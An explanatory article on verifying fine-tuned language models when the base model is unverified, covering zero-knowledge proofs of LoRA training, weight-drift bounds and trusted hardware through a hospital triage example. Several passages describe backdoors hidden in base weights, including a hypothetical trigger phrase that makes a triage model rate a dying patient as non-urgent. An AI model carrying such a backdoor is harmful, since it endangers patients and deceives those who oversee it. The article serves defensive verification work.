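# Verifying fine-tuned models when the base model itself is unverified

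## What is being verified, and whom does the verifier have to trust?

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so most organisations start from weights that someone else has trained. Often these belong to an open-weight model, whose publisher lets anyone download, inspect, change and run the weights. The organisation then fine-tunes the model, which means training it a little further on a smaller dataset, usually for one task. The starting weights are called the base checkpoint, or base.

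Buyers of fine-tuned models rarely see the training, so researchers have developed ways for fine-tuners to give evidence of what they did: cryptographic proofs, repetition of parts of the computation, and hardware that signs statements about the code it runs. Most of this evidence covers only the changes made after the fine-tuner downloaded the base model. Buyers often have little more than the publisher's claims to rely on for the base model itself.

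### A hospital buys a triage model

Suppose a hospital wants help with triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. A contractor downloads an open-weight base model, trains a small addition to it on records of past emergency visits, and sells the result to the hospital. A hosting firm runs the model on servers inside the hospital's network. The hospital, or an auditor acting for it, wants to know what the hospital has bought.

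The hospital is invented, but research groups already fine-tune open-weight models for emergency care. Zhang, Guo and Gong (2026), in *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support*, adapted eight such models of 1 to 8 billion weights, using 2,083 cases from the MIMIC-IV hospital database. They wanted models that a hospital can run itself, because commercial models usually require patient data to leave the hospital. Their best adapted model, built on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, matched the recorded triage level in 65.98% of test cases, against 62.68% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 without fine-tuning. Sonnet scored higher, 82.54% to 80.62%, on a looser measure that tolerates some over-triage, and the study included no trial on new patients. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, trained Qwen2.5-7B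 on 117,247 records from a children's hospital.

### What the contractor changes and what it inherits

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. If the base has weights Φ₀, the finished model has Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ contains as many numbers as the base. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which trains far fewer numbers, and both triage studies used some form of it. The fine-tuner freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, beside it, so that the layer computes (W + BA)x for an input x. Together, B and A are the adapter, and its rank r is the narrow dimension they share.

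As *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out, a *LoRA* adapter of rank r for a matrix with n_in inputs and n_out outputs needs r × (n_in + n_out) numbers. A rank-8 adapter for a 4096 by 4096 matrix therefore has 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 numbers, or 0.39% of the matrix's 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, which Zhang and colleagues chose, the figure doubles to 0.78%. They attached adapters only to the attention projections, the matrices the model uses to relate one part of a text to another. The publisher's original weights stay unchanged in every matrix, with or without an adapter.

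B contains only zeros before training, so the adapted model starts out computing exactly what the base computes, including anything undesirable in it. The contractor can merge the adapter into the base before delivery by storing W + BA as a single matrix. Any of the 16.8 million entries may then differ from the base, although someone who holds the base can subtract it and recover a difference of rank 8 at most (up to rounding). The 0.39% figure therefore measures how much the contractor trained, not how many numbers in the delivered file changed or how much the model's behaviour changed.

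"Base" is also a relative term, since the model being fine-tuned may itself be a fine-tune. Aljohani and colleagues split their data into ten parts and trained on them in sequence, starting each run from the previous run's checkpoint. Public models form longer chains. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and found extensive lines of fine-tunes. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of downloads there go to models that have been through two or more rounds of derivation. A contractor who downloads one of these inherits the work of several parties, some of whom it may never have heard of.

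Of the flaws a fine-tuned model can inherit from its base, the one that worries security researchers most is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen condition, the trigger, is met. In image models the trigger is often a small patch in the corner of a picture, as Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) explains. In a triage model it might be a particular phrase in the nurse's note that makes the model rate a dying patient as non-urgent. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes backdoors, which sit in the weights, from tampering with a model's code. A scan for malicious code can therefore miss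 a backdoor, and so can ordinary test cases, which are unlikely to contain the trigger. Backdoors are a practical concern, since ProjectDiscovery recently hid one in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the eight models in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues.

### Four parties and what each could falsify

| Party | In the example | What it could falsify |
|---|---|---|
| Base publisher | The company whose weights the contractor downloaded | How it trained the base, on what data, from which earlier model, and whether it added a backdoor |
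| Fine-tuner | The contractor | Which base it used, which records it trained on, which steps and settings it applied |
| Host | The firm running the servers | Which model actually answers the nurses |
| Verifier | The hospital or its auditor | Whether it performed the check, and what the result was |

When someone alters a base model and uploads it again, everyone who downloads that copy has to trust that person in place of the original publisher. Even an honest contractor may start fine-tuning from the wrong file.

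Designers of proofs have paid most attention to the fine-tuner. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol with a trainer, a verifier and an optional notary that records commitments. It lists six ways the trainer might cheat: using forbidden examples, altering settings, skipping or repeating steps, tampering with the optimiser's internal state, exceeding the permitted rounding error, or doctoring the manifest that describes the run. The base model's publisher is not a party to the protocol, and none of the six attacks involves one. This scope is fair for a proof about training, but a hospital relying on such a proof has not checked the company in the first row of the table.

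Even if the contractor proves everything about the file it delivers, the hosting firm could simply load a smaller, cheaper model instead. The proof would still be valid, but it wouldn't cover the model that answers the nurses. A hospital can remove this risk by running its own servers and checking that the file it loads is the one the proof covers.

A dishonest verifier matters when the hospital relies on someone else's audit. An auditor paid by the contractor could certify a proof it never checked. Evidence that anyone can check reduces this risk because the hospital can run the check itself.

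### The tools

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, the digest. Changing one bit of the file changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same digest under a sound hash function. The contractor can therefore commit to an exact base model by publishing its digest. This is the simplest kind of commitment, a short value that lets others detect any later change to the data. A commitment to patient records should also hide them, which a bare digest may not do, because an outsider can guess a short record, hash the guess and compare the digests. A hiding commitment prevents this by mixing in a secret random number. Neither kind shows that the data are true or harmless.

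A Merkle tree is a commitment to a long list that lets a verifier check single items. The contractor hashes each record to form a leaf, hashes the leaves in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one digest, the root, remains. To show later that a record is in the list, the contractor reveals the neighbouring digests along the path from its leaf to the root, and the verifier recomputes the root from them. For the 117,247 records of Aljohani and colleagues, a path would be 17 digests long. In the protocol of Akgül and colleagues, each leaf covers an example, its label and metadata such as its source and licence.

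With a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing beyond its truth. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff formalised the idea in 1985, as IEEE's *Zero Knowledge Proof* recounts. NIST, the US standards institute, describes a common form in which the prover shows that it knows secret information, the witness, consistent with a public instance. In the hospital's case the instance would contain the digest of the base, the declared training procedure, the commitment to the records and the digest of the finished model. The witness would be the records themselves and the intermediate numbers of the training run. Such a proof must have these properties:

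- Completeness: an honest prover with a true statement convinces an honest verifier.
- Soundness: a prover with a false statement fails, except with negligible probability. Where this holds only against cheaters with bounded computing power, *Zero-Knowledge (ZK)* uses the stricter name "argument".
- Hiding, or zero-knowledge proper: the verifier learns nothing about the witness. Formally, a simulator that has only the public statement can generate a transcript indistinguishable from the real exchange.

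Soundness covers only the exact statement being proved. If the statement is that a model was fine-tuned from a base model with a certain digest, the proof can be valid even if someone lied about how that base model was made.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from its operator. The processor hashes the code loaded there, a step called measurement, and signs the result with a key that only the hardware holds. This signed statement is called an attestation. Organisations' signed statements are also called attestations, so the meaning depends on who signed. Akgül and colleagues use enclaves (another name for such areas) from Intel and ARM to show that their sampling software is unmodified. They add that TEEs alone cannot settle disputes over which data a trainer used or whether the training followed the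 declared policy. With a TEE, the hospital can trust the contractor somewhat less, but it has to trust the chip maker.

### Four claims that "verified" can mean

A contractor who calls its triage model verified might mean any of these:

1. The model came from a particular base.
2. The training computation ran as declared.
3. The training used particular data.
4. The model behaves in a particular way.

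Evidence for one of them is not evidence for another, though the claims are easy to run together.

Models fine-tuned from different bases can score almost the same. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B with an adapter scored 65.98% on exact triage level and Mistral-7B with an adapter scored 65.74%. Llama-3.2-1B, a far smaller model, reached 65.25% after full fine-tuning. The standard deviations over five training runs were between 1.6 and 1.9 points. A contractor could promise one of these models and deliver another, and the hospital would not be able to tell from the score. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA that advises users of open-weight models to establish provenance before behaviour: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves."

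A release's name isn't good evidence about its base model either. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* points out that some models in NVIDIA's Nemotron family descend from Qwen weights, and others from Meta's Llama or NVIDIA's own weights. NVIDIA documents this publicly, but a buyer who reads only the family name would not know who pre-trained the model.

Computation and data are harder to keep apart, because the proof of Akgül and colleagues deliberately joins them, requiring each update to follow the declared optimiser and each batch to come from the committed dataset. Either can still fail separately, since a contractor could run the declared optimiser correctly on records from the wrong hospital, or commit to the right records and then skip half the steps. Even the declared dataset can be poor. Aljohani and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write the short case summaries on which they then trained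 it, keeping the triage levels that nurses had assigned. A physician checked 50 summaries and judged 90% of them faithful to the notes, with most of the others leaving something out. A commitment to that dataset would lock in the flawed summaries along with the sound ones. It would also lock in text that the unverified base had produced, so in a pipeline like this the base affects the final model through the data as well as through the weights.

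Finally, a model's behaviour is known only in the cases somebody has tested. The adapted Mistral model, whose headline score was 65.74%, recognised 8 of the 33 most urgent patients in the test set as most urgent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised none of them. These failures were not visible in the headline scores, and they occurred without anyone tampering with either model. A backdoor poses the same problem, except that an adversary chooses the untested case in which the model misbehaves.

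The same four claims arise about the base model: which earlier model it came from, whether its publisher trained it as described, what data it was trained on, and how it behaves. The hospital can test the behaviour, but it usually cannot inspect the data. F5 Labs, a security research group quoted by Help Net Security, found that publishers of Chinese open-weight models mostly do not disclose their training data, and that outsiders have no guarantee of the training pipeline's integrity. The contractor can commit to a digest of the base, but the digest neither discloses the data nor provides that guarantee.

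## What does a zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning establish?

A digest of the base model fixes the starting point of a training run. A zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning connects that starting point, step by step, to the model the contractor delivers. Akgül and colleagues specify a protocol for LoRA from dataset to certificate. Another group worked out the proof of a single LoRA step in more detail and measured the resources it requires on models of up to 13 billion weights.

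### The statement the contractor proves

Akgül and colleagues call their protocol Verifiable Fine-Tuning, or VFT. The verifier holds these public values:

- h₀ = H(θ₀), the digest of the base weights θ₀ under a hash function H.
- Π, the training program: the loss function, optimiser, learning-rate schedule, adapter rank, numerical precision, number of steps and rule for random seeds.
- c_D = Com(D), a commitment to the dataset D.

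After T steps, the contractor hands over a proof π and either the final weights θ_T or only their digest h_T. It does not reveal the batches (the examples used at each step), the activations (the numbers passed between layers) or the optimiser's internal state.

The proof establishes that there are private batches and optimiser states for which T applications of the declared update rule turn the weights committed to by h₀ into those committed to by h_T. The batches must obey the sampling rule and belong to the committed dataset. The proof therefore covers the model's origin, the computation and the data. It does not constrain the model's behaviour, and it takes the base weights θ₀ as given, so a base model with a backdoor satisfies it as well as a clean one.

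The update rule in VFT is AdamW, a common optimiser. For each trainable number it keeps a running average m of the gradient g (the slope of the loss with respect to that number) and a running average v of the gradient's square:

m_{t+1} = β₁m_t + (1 − β₁)g_t

v_{t+1} = β₂v_t + (1 − β₂)g_t²

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η_t m̂_{t+1} / (√v̂_{t+1} + ε) − η_t λθ_t

Here η_t is the learning rate, λ pulls weights towards zero, ε prevents division by zero, and the hats mark averages corrected for starting at zero. If a contractor changes any of these constants partway through, the updates no longer satisfy the equations. Akgül and colleagues tested sudden jumps in the learning rate and an altered β₂, and report that the proofs failed at once.

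### From commitment to certificate

Before training, the contractor publishes c_D, h₀ and a digest of the manifest, which lists data sources, licences, preprocessing code, adapter placement and permitted approximation errors. If a notary records these values, the contractor can't later swap in a dataset that suits the result better. In the dataset's Merkle tree, the leaf for an example x with label y is H(x ‖ y ‖ meta). This hash includes no secret random number, so a contractor with patient records should add one before revealing any leaves.

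The contractor then samples batches in one of two ways. With a public seed, the verifier can regenerate the list of examples for every step, and the contractor supplies a Merkle path for each example. With private sampling, the contractor proves in zero knowledge that the examples are in the tree, without revealing which ones they are. Akgül and colleagues put the extra proving time at about 6%. Either way, a contractor could complete several runs with different seeds and publish the one it prefers, unless someone else picks the seed after the commitments are on record.

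The manifest can also cap categories of data. The contractor proves that Σ M e_t ≤ γ over one pass through the data, where M is a table of zeros and ones that assigns examples to categories, e_t marks the examples used at step t, and γ lists the caps. Akgül and colleagues simulate a policy that limits medical items to 5%. A hospital could use the same inequality to require that no clinic supplied more than a tenth of the training cases. But the proof relies on the category labels in the metadata, so a contractor who mislabels a record will still pass.

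For each training step the contractor then generates a proof that ties the digest before the step to the digest after it. The frozen base weights enter through public digests, and the proof requires them to match at every step, so only the adapter can change. The digests form a chain:

h_{t+1} = H(h_t ‖ H(Δ_t) ‖ η_t ‖ meta_t)

where Δ_t is the update. Skipping or repeating a step breaks the chain. However, Akgül and colleagues also define h_t as the plain digest of the weights at step t, and the two definitions conflict. A hospital can compute a plain digest from the file it receives, but it can't compute a chained one without a record of every step. The step proofs also bind commitments to the adapter, which could supply the missing link, but Akgül and colleagues don't explain how the hospital would use them.

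The contractor aggregates the proofs by recursion so that the hospital doesn't have to check thousands of them separately. In each round, the contractor proves that it has correctly verified two earlier proofs, and this new proof becomes an input to the next round. Combining proofs in pairs reduces 10,000 step proofs to one in 14 rounds. The hospital checks this last proof against h₀, Π and c_D. Akgül and colleagues report a final proof of 4.1 MB that takes 181 milliseconds to verify.

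### How one LoRA step becomes a proof

Earlier systems proved the training of much smaller networks. In VeriML, a service provider commits to the intermediate states of training and later proves a random sample of the iterations, for linear models and shallow networks. zkDL (2023) covered the forward and backward passes of image networks with tens of millions of weights. Kaizen (2024) aggregated proofs recursively across training steps for networks of moderate size. *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues), presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026, recounts this history and extends the approach to LoRA on transformers, the layered networks behind large language models.

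Proof systems of this kind compute in a finite field, using whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. Addition and multiplication are exact in such a field. A LoRA step consists mostly of matrix products, which need only these two operations. Liao and colleagues prove the matrix products with the sumcheck protocol, using a field with about 2²⁵⁴ elements.

Suppose the contractor claims that Z = XY, where X has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), Y has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and Z has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Number the rows and columns 0 and 1. Each matrix becomes a polynomial that reproduces its entries when the variables are 0 or 1:

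X̃(u, w) = 1 + 2u + w

Ỹ(w, v) = 5 + 2w + v

Z̃(u, v) = 19 + 24u + 3v + 4uv

X̃(1, 0), for example, is 3, the first entry of the second row of X. The polynomials also have values at every other point, so the verifier can test the claim somewhere the contractor could not have predicted. If Z is correct, then Z̃(u, v) equals X̃(u, 0)Ỹ(0, v) + X̃(u, 1)Ỹ(1, v) for all u and v. The check runs as follows:

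1. The verifier picks u = 3 and v = 2 at random. The claimed Z gives Z̃(3, 2) = 121.
2. The contractor sends the polynomial g(w) = X̃(3, w)Ỹ(w, 2) = (7 + w)(7 + 2w) = 49 + 21w + 2w².
3. The verifier confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 49 + 72 = 121.
4. The verifier picks w = 5 at random, where g(5) = 204, and asks for X̃(3, 5) and Ỹ(5, 2). These are 12 and 17, and 12 × 17 = 204.

The contractor committed to X and Y beforehand with a polynomial commitment, which lets it prove the value of a committed polynomial at one point and reveal nothing else. (The full zero-knowledge version hides the 12 and the 17 as well.)

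Now suppose the contractor had written 20 in place of 19. The value in the first step becomes 123, so the contractor needs a false polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 123. It might send 49 + 23w + 2w², which passes the third step but gives 214 at w = 5, where the true product gives 204. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so in a field of 2²⁵⁴ elements a random w will almost certainly reveal that the polynomial is false. For two 4096 by 4096 matrices, the protocol needs 12 such rounds over w, while computing the product takes about 69 billion multiplications. In practice, the contractor derives each "random" choice by hashing everything it has committed to so far, which stops it from choosing convenient values and lets it produce the proof without any back-and-forth.

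The values of u and v must be chosen at random before the sum over w begins. Liao and colleagues print the check as one sum over all values of u, w and v, which would prove only that the errors in Z add up to zero. A contractor who raised one entry of Z by 1 and lowered another by 1 would pass. Elsewhere they describe fixing claims at random points, so their software may well run the check correctly.

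### Lookup tables for everything else

Softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, uses exponentials, and SwiGLU applies a curved function inside each layer. Neither reduces to a few additions and multiplications, so Liao and colleagues use lookup arguments. The two sides agree on a public table of inputs and their correct outputs, and the contractor proves that every input-output pair it used appears in the table. A random multiplier α combines each pair (x, y) into the single number x + αy, so the contractor has to show that every number in a secret list S occurs in the public table T.

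It does this by comparing two sums of fractions. Take T = {1, 2, 5, 9} and S = {2, 5, 2}. The contractor commits to how often each table entry occurs in S, here 0, 2, 1 and 0 times, and the verifier picks a random β. Then

1/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 5) + 1/(β + 2) = 2/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 5).

If S contained a 3, the left side would include 1/(β + 3), and no counts could make the two sides equal except at a few unlucky values of β. A sumcheck proves the two sums are equal without revealing S.

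Lookup tables can't be too large, so Liao and colleagues limit each one to 2¹⁶ (65,536) entries. For SwiGLU, they write each input as z = ζz′ + r, look up the rounded value z′, and use two more lookups to show that the rounding is correct and the remainder r is small enough. For softmax, they first shift the scores so that each probability becomes a single exponential e^x, then split x into five digits and give each digit its own table. Since e^(a+b) = e^a × e^b, multiplying the five results gives the probability. A single table covering the same range would need up to 2⁸⁰ entries.

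The correct shift is the one that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Liao and colleagues compute it that way, but their list of softmax checks doesn't include the sum, so a contractor could scale a whole row of attention up or down. Akgül and colleagues require a check of the sum in their specification.

### Gradients and the update

After the forward pass, the contractor works backwards through the layers to find the gradients. Liao and colleagues attach adapters to the value-projection matrix W_V in each layer's attention mechanism. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W_V + BA, the adapter's gradients are GAᵀ for B and BᵀG for A. The contractor multiplies each gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the corresponding matrix. These steps are matrix arithmetic, so sumcheck covers them, and the derivative of SwiGLU has its own lookup table.

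Computing G requires backpropagating the gradient through the frozen layers above, so most of the proof concerns the base model's weights, even though fine-tuning never changes them.

A zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning shows that the contractor correctly evaluated the formulas its designers put into it. The gradient formula that Liao and colleagues print for a transformer omits the term that comes from adding each sub-layer's input back to its output. It also omits part of the derivative of layer normalisation (a rescaling of the activations before each sub-layer). If their software follows the printed formula, a valid proof would show that the contractor evaluated that formula correctly, even though ordinary training software computes a different gradient.

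| | Akgül and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter placement | Attention and feed-forward matrices | Value-projection matrices only |
| Optimiser | AdamW | Plain gradient descent |
| Choice of batch | Proved against the dataset commitment | Carried out, with no proof listed |
| Loss | Part of the proved step | Computed, with no proof listed |
| Links between steps | Hash chain and one aggregated proof | A set of separate proofs |
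| Base weights | Public digest | Hidden, with a commitment |

The unproved loss could matter a great deal, because the backward pass starts from the difference between the model's predictions and the correct labels. If nothing in the proof ties that starting gradient to the labels, a contractor could choose its own gradient and train the adapter towards almost anything. Layer normalisation is also missing from the list of proved operations. Without a dataset check, the hospital learns that training used some data, but not whether it was the records the contractor promised. Designers could add these checks with the same tools, but the proof would take more computation than Liao and colleagues measured.

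### What a full run would cost

Liao and colleagues timed one step on a single NVIDIA A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory, using a batch of one example. The smallest and slowest of their six models mark out the range:

| | Llama-3.2-3B | OPT-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Proving | 122 s | 249 s |
| Generating commitments | 156 s | 554 s |
| Verifying | 1.9 s | 3.7 s |
| Size of commitments | 136 MB | 233 MB |

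Without a proof, the same step on Llama-3.2-3B took 0.89 seconds. Proving it took 137 times as long, or 312 times with the commitments included. Liao and colleagues describe the gap as about three orders of magnitude, which is somewhat larger than their own figures for this model show. They don't state the length of the example, so it is hard to estimate timings for other examples, since the number of attention scores grows with the square of the length.

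Suppose the contractor makes one pass over 16,000 examples with OPT-13B. Proving and commitments together take about 803 seconds per example, so the run would take 149 days on one GPU if the time grows in proportion to the number of examples. This assumes that the contractor repeats the commitments at every step. *VeriLoRA* describes them as commitments to the model's weights, and since the base is frozen, the contractor could in principle make most of them once, which would shorten the run to about 46 days. But *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same work under its original title, gives identical timings and describes the commitments as covering intermediate computations, which change at every step. The plausible range is therefore 46 to 149 days.

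A contractor with 32 GPUs could cut the 149 days to under five if the proofs of separate steps can run in parallel, as the VFT design allows. A larger dataset would take longer. One pass over the 117,247 children's hospital records in the triage study by Aljohani and colleagues would take 165 GPU-days at the proving speed of the 3-billion-weight model, not counting commitments, and that study used a model more than twice the size.

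The hospital has much less work to do, but without aggregation it would still have to verify 16,000 proofs at 3.7 seconds each, which would take about 17 hours.

### A much faster claim

Akgül and colleagues report 16.8 seconds per step for adapters of rank 8 and 31.2 seconds for rank 16. Their standard batch has 64 examples of up to 2,048 tokens (word fragments), so rank 8 takes about a quarter of a second per example. They used a server with up to four 80 GB GPUs. Even if all four were in use, this would be more than 100 times faster per GPU than what Liao and colleagues measured for their smallest model, although VFT covers a more complicated optimiser and also checks the data.

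There are good reasons to doubt these figures. The paper is a preprint that names no base model and gives no parameter count, and it mentions scripts and container files without linking to any. The parameter count matters because a proof for a model with 10 billion weights would be a much greater achievement than one for a model with 100 million.

The numbers that Akgül and colleagues report are also hard to reconcile. Nearly all the arithmetic in a LoRA step happens in the frozen matrices, since a rank-16 adapter adds less than 1% to the parameters of a 4096 by 4096 matrix. Doubling the rank should therefore barely change the time needed to prove the whole step, yet the reported time almost doubles. Their formula for proof size has terms for trainable parameters and attention, but none for the frozen matrices. They also say that a step on a single attention block needs a few million constraints,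 which are the equations the contractor's numbers must satisfy, but one attention head processing 2,048 tokens already computes 4.2 million scores. Their 200,000 training pairs make 3,125 batches of 64, yet they report aggregation times for passes of 10,000 steps.

The protocol may still be sound, and the reported times might describe a narrower computation than the one in the formal statement. But until someone releases code or repeats the measurements, VFT is more useful as a specification of what a complete proof should contain than as evidence of how long one takes to produce. The timings by Liao and colleagues are a better guide to that, even though they cover less, because they come with published code and passed peer review at a conference.

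### Whole numbers in place of floating point

GPUs normally train models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. That order can vary between machines. Both proof systems instead use fixed-point arithmetic, in which every number is a whole multiple of a small unit. Akgül and colleagues use 14 fractional bits by default, so the unit is 1/16,384, and 0.1 becomes 1,638 units, or about 0.09998.

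That precision is coarse for an optimiser. An update smaller than half a unit, about 0.00003, rounds to zero. The constant ε = 10⁻⁸ in their declared AdamW settings also rounds to zero, unless they use an undescribed finer scale there. They warn that larger models may need 20 fractional bits for AdamW to stay stable, but even 20 bits would round this ε to zero.

If the contractor trains in fixed point and delivers the resulting model, the proof covers that model, but its quality is somewhat lower. Akgül and colleagues measured a 2.2% rise in perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, on their English data at rank 8. Liao and colleagues report no measure of model quality.

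A contractor might prefer to train normally on GPUs and prove only that a fixed-point copy of the computation stays close, so the proof has to tolerate small differences. Akgül and colleagues accept a step if each coordinate is within τ = δ + ε_fxp of the value the update rule gives, where δ is the permitted softmax error and ε_fxp is the rounding error. Their default for δ is 0.003. AdamW typically changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, and LoRA learning rates are often around 0.0001. Taken literally, the test would accept a deviation about 30 times the size of the honest update.

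The proof enforces the tolerance at every step, which they argue prevents anyone from exploiting it, but deviations within the limit can still add up. Over 3,125 steps at 0.003 each, a dishonest contractor could shift an adapter weight by more than 9, when such weights usually stay well below 1. A sound design would need either a far tighter tolerance on the weights themselves or exact equality with the fixed-point run.

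### When the base stays hidden

Liao and colleagues place the pre-trained weights in the hidden witness, which suits a company that fine-tunes a secret model. A hospital that receives such a proof from a contractor learns that the contractor used one committed base throughout, but not which base. The contractor could therefore train a model on forbidden records, commit to it as the base, and then prove that it correctly fine-tuned that base on permitted records.

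An open-weight base doesn't need this secrecy. The contractor can reveal the random numbers it mixed into the commitment, and the hospital can recompute the commitment from its own download of the base. In VFT the digest h₀ is public from the start, which makes the check simpler. But Akgül and colleagues use hash functions such as Poseidon, which take little computation to evaluate inside a proof, while publishers usually list digests from other functions, such as SHA-256, so the hospital can't just compare h₀ with the digest on the publisher's website. It has to download the base, convert the weights to the agreed format and compute h₀ itself. If it accepts the contractor's h₀ without doing so, it learns no more about the base than it would from a hidden commitment.

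## Can a verifier bound how far a model has moved from its base?

Proving every training step is slow because the proof must cover the whole base model again for each batch. Another kind of proof takes less computation because it skips the training and compares only the weights before and after it. If the base has weights W₀ and the finished model has weights W\*, the drift is the difference Δ = W\* − W₀. A contractor who proves that the drift is small or has a simple structure shows that it hasn't replaced the model or rebuilt large parts of it.

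Fine-tuning integrity (FTI), a scheme from 2026, lets a verifier check that a model has stayed within set limits of its base. The verifier holds commitments to the base and fine-tuned weights, along with a policy that limits how far each block of weights, such as an attention matrix, may drift. The contractor then proves in zero knowledge that every block complies. The proof doesn't cover the data or the optimiser, so a contractor could edit the weights by hand and still pass.

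Like the proofs of training, FTI assumes a trusted base. If the base had a backdoor and a contractor returned it unchanged, the model would have zero drift and would satisfy any policy.

### When the hospital needs such a proof

A hospital that has both the base and fine-tuned weights can measure the drift without a proof by subtracting one from the other. It can also run backdoor detectors on the difference. FTI is useful when the contractor keeps W\* secret, for instance because it sells access to the model over a network.

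The designers argue that a short proof is possible only if the drift has some structure. Their theorem states that for unstructured drift, a proof that holds even against cheaters with unlimited computing power must grow in proportion to the number of weights. But in the theorem the verifier can see both W₀ and W\*, so it can count the changed weights without a proof. The lower bound therefore can't hold as stated, although the three tests below don't depend on it.

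### Three limits on drift

An FTI policy can use any of these limits, or several at once:

- **Norm:** ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε, where ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- **Rank:** rank(Δ) ≤ r, which means that Δ is a sum of at most r matrices, each the product of one column and one row. A LoRA adapter of rank r has this form by construction.
- **Sparsity:** at most k entries of Δ differ from zero.

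A policy might limit the rank of the change to attention matrices, the norm of the change to feed-forward matrices, and the number of changed entries in the word embedding table. For LoRA, the designers suggest a rank limit equal to the adapter's rank or slightly above it, or twice the adapter's rank when the verifier doesn't know the training method exactly. For the norm, they suggest a limit of two to three times what legitimate reference runs produce.

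### The rank test

The contractor turns each matrix into a polynomial whose coefficients are the matrix's entries. The power of X gives the row and the power of Y gives the column. Suppose the adapter consists of the column B = (1, 2) and the row A = (3, 5). The drift then has rows (3, 5) and (6, 10), and its polynomial factors:

P(X, Y) = 3 + 5Y + 6X + 10XY = (1 + 2X)(3 + 5Y)

A drift of rank r is a sum of r such products. For this rank-1 example, the test runs as follows:

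1. The contractor commits to the polynomials for W₀ and W\*, and to the factors f(X) = 1 + 2X and g(Y) = 3 + 5Y.
2. The verifier picks a random point, say x = 4 and y = 7.
3. The contractor reveals the value of each polynomial there and proves that it matches the commitment. The values for W\* and W₀ differ by 342, while f(4) = 9 and g(7) = 38.
4. The verifier confirms that 9 × 38 = 342.

Suppose the contractor has also raised the last weight by 1. The drift now has rows (3, 5) and (6, 11) and rank 2, and its value at the random point is 370. No single pair f and g can reproduce this drift, so for any pair the contractor commits to, the drift's polynomial minus the product of f and g is a polynomial Q that isn't zero everywhere.

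By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, if Q is a nonzero polynomial of total degree D and the verifier draws x and y at random from a field with q elements, the chance that Q(x, y) = 0 is at most D/q. With the factors above, Q is XY, which is zero only when x or y is zero. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, D is at most 8,190. The field in the FTI prototype has about 2²⁵⁵ elements, so a cheating contractor's chance of passing is below 1 in 2²⁴¹. As in the sumcheck protocol, the contractor must commit before it learns the random point.

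At rank 8 the contractor reveals 18 values, however large the matrix is.

### The sparsity test

Here the contractor treats all the weights as one long list.

1. It commits to the drift it declares, Δ′, and to a list of marks, with a 1 for each weight that it admits changing and a 0 for every other weight.
2. It proves that the marks add up to at most k, that Δ′ is zero wherever the mark is zero, and that W\* = W₀ + Δ′ at the marked positions. (The proof must also force every mark to be 0 or 1, or negative marks could offset extra changes.)
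3. The verifier picks a random multiplier for each weight.
4. The contractor proves that the weighted sum of W\* minus the weighted sum of W₀ equals the weighted sum of Δ′.

If the contractor changed a weight without declaring it, the two sides agree only if the random multipliers cancel the discrepancy, which happens with probability 1/q. Repeating the last two steps t times reduces this probability to 1/qᵗ. The marks stay hidden, so the verifier learns an upper bound on how many weights changed but not which ones.

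### The norm test and its threshold

The norm test is the weakest of the three. It uses random projections, which compress the whole drift into a few numbers:

1. The contractor commits to W₀ and W\*.
2. The verifier generates m random patterns, each of which gives every weight in the block a sign, +1 or −1.
3. For each pattern, the contractor adds up the drift with those signs to get a single number z, and commits to it.
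4. The contractor proves that each z is correct and no larger in size than a threshold τ.

Positive and negative terms partly cancel, and on average z² equals ‖Δ‖². FTI sets τ = ε√(2 ln(2m/δ)), which is high enough for an honest contractor with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε to pass all m checks with probability at least 1 − δ.

Conversely, the designers' theorem guarantees that anyone who passes has a drift at most modestly above ε. For m = 100 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 1.47ε. The designers report that their prototype rejects any drift more than 10% over the limit.

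A short calculation, not made by the designers, contradicts both figures. Suppose a contractor changes a single weight by s. Every pattern multiplies s by +1 or −1, so every projection has size exactly s, and the contractor passes whenever s ≤ τ. For m = 100 and δ = 0.01, τ is 4.45ε, so the contractor can exceed the permitted norm more than fourfold with no risk of rejection. Adding patterns doesn't help, because τ rises with m.

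The test is only slightly more likely to reject drift spread evenly over many weights. The projections of such drift roughly follow a bell curve with standard deviation ‖Δ‖, so the test rejects it about one time in five at 1.47ε and about one time in 200 at 1.1ε. The drift must reach about 2.2ε for the test to reject it 99% of the time.

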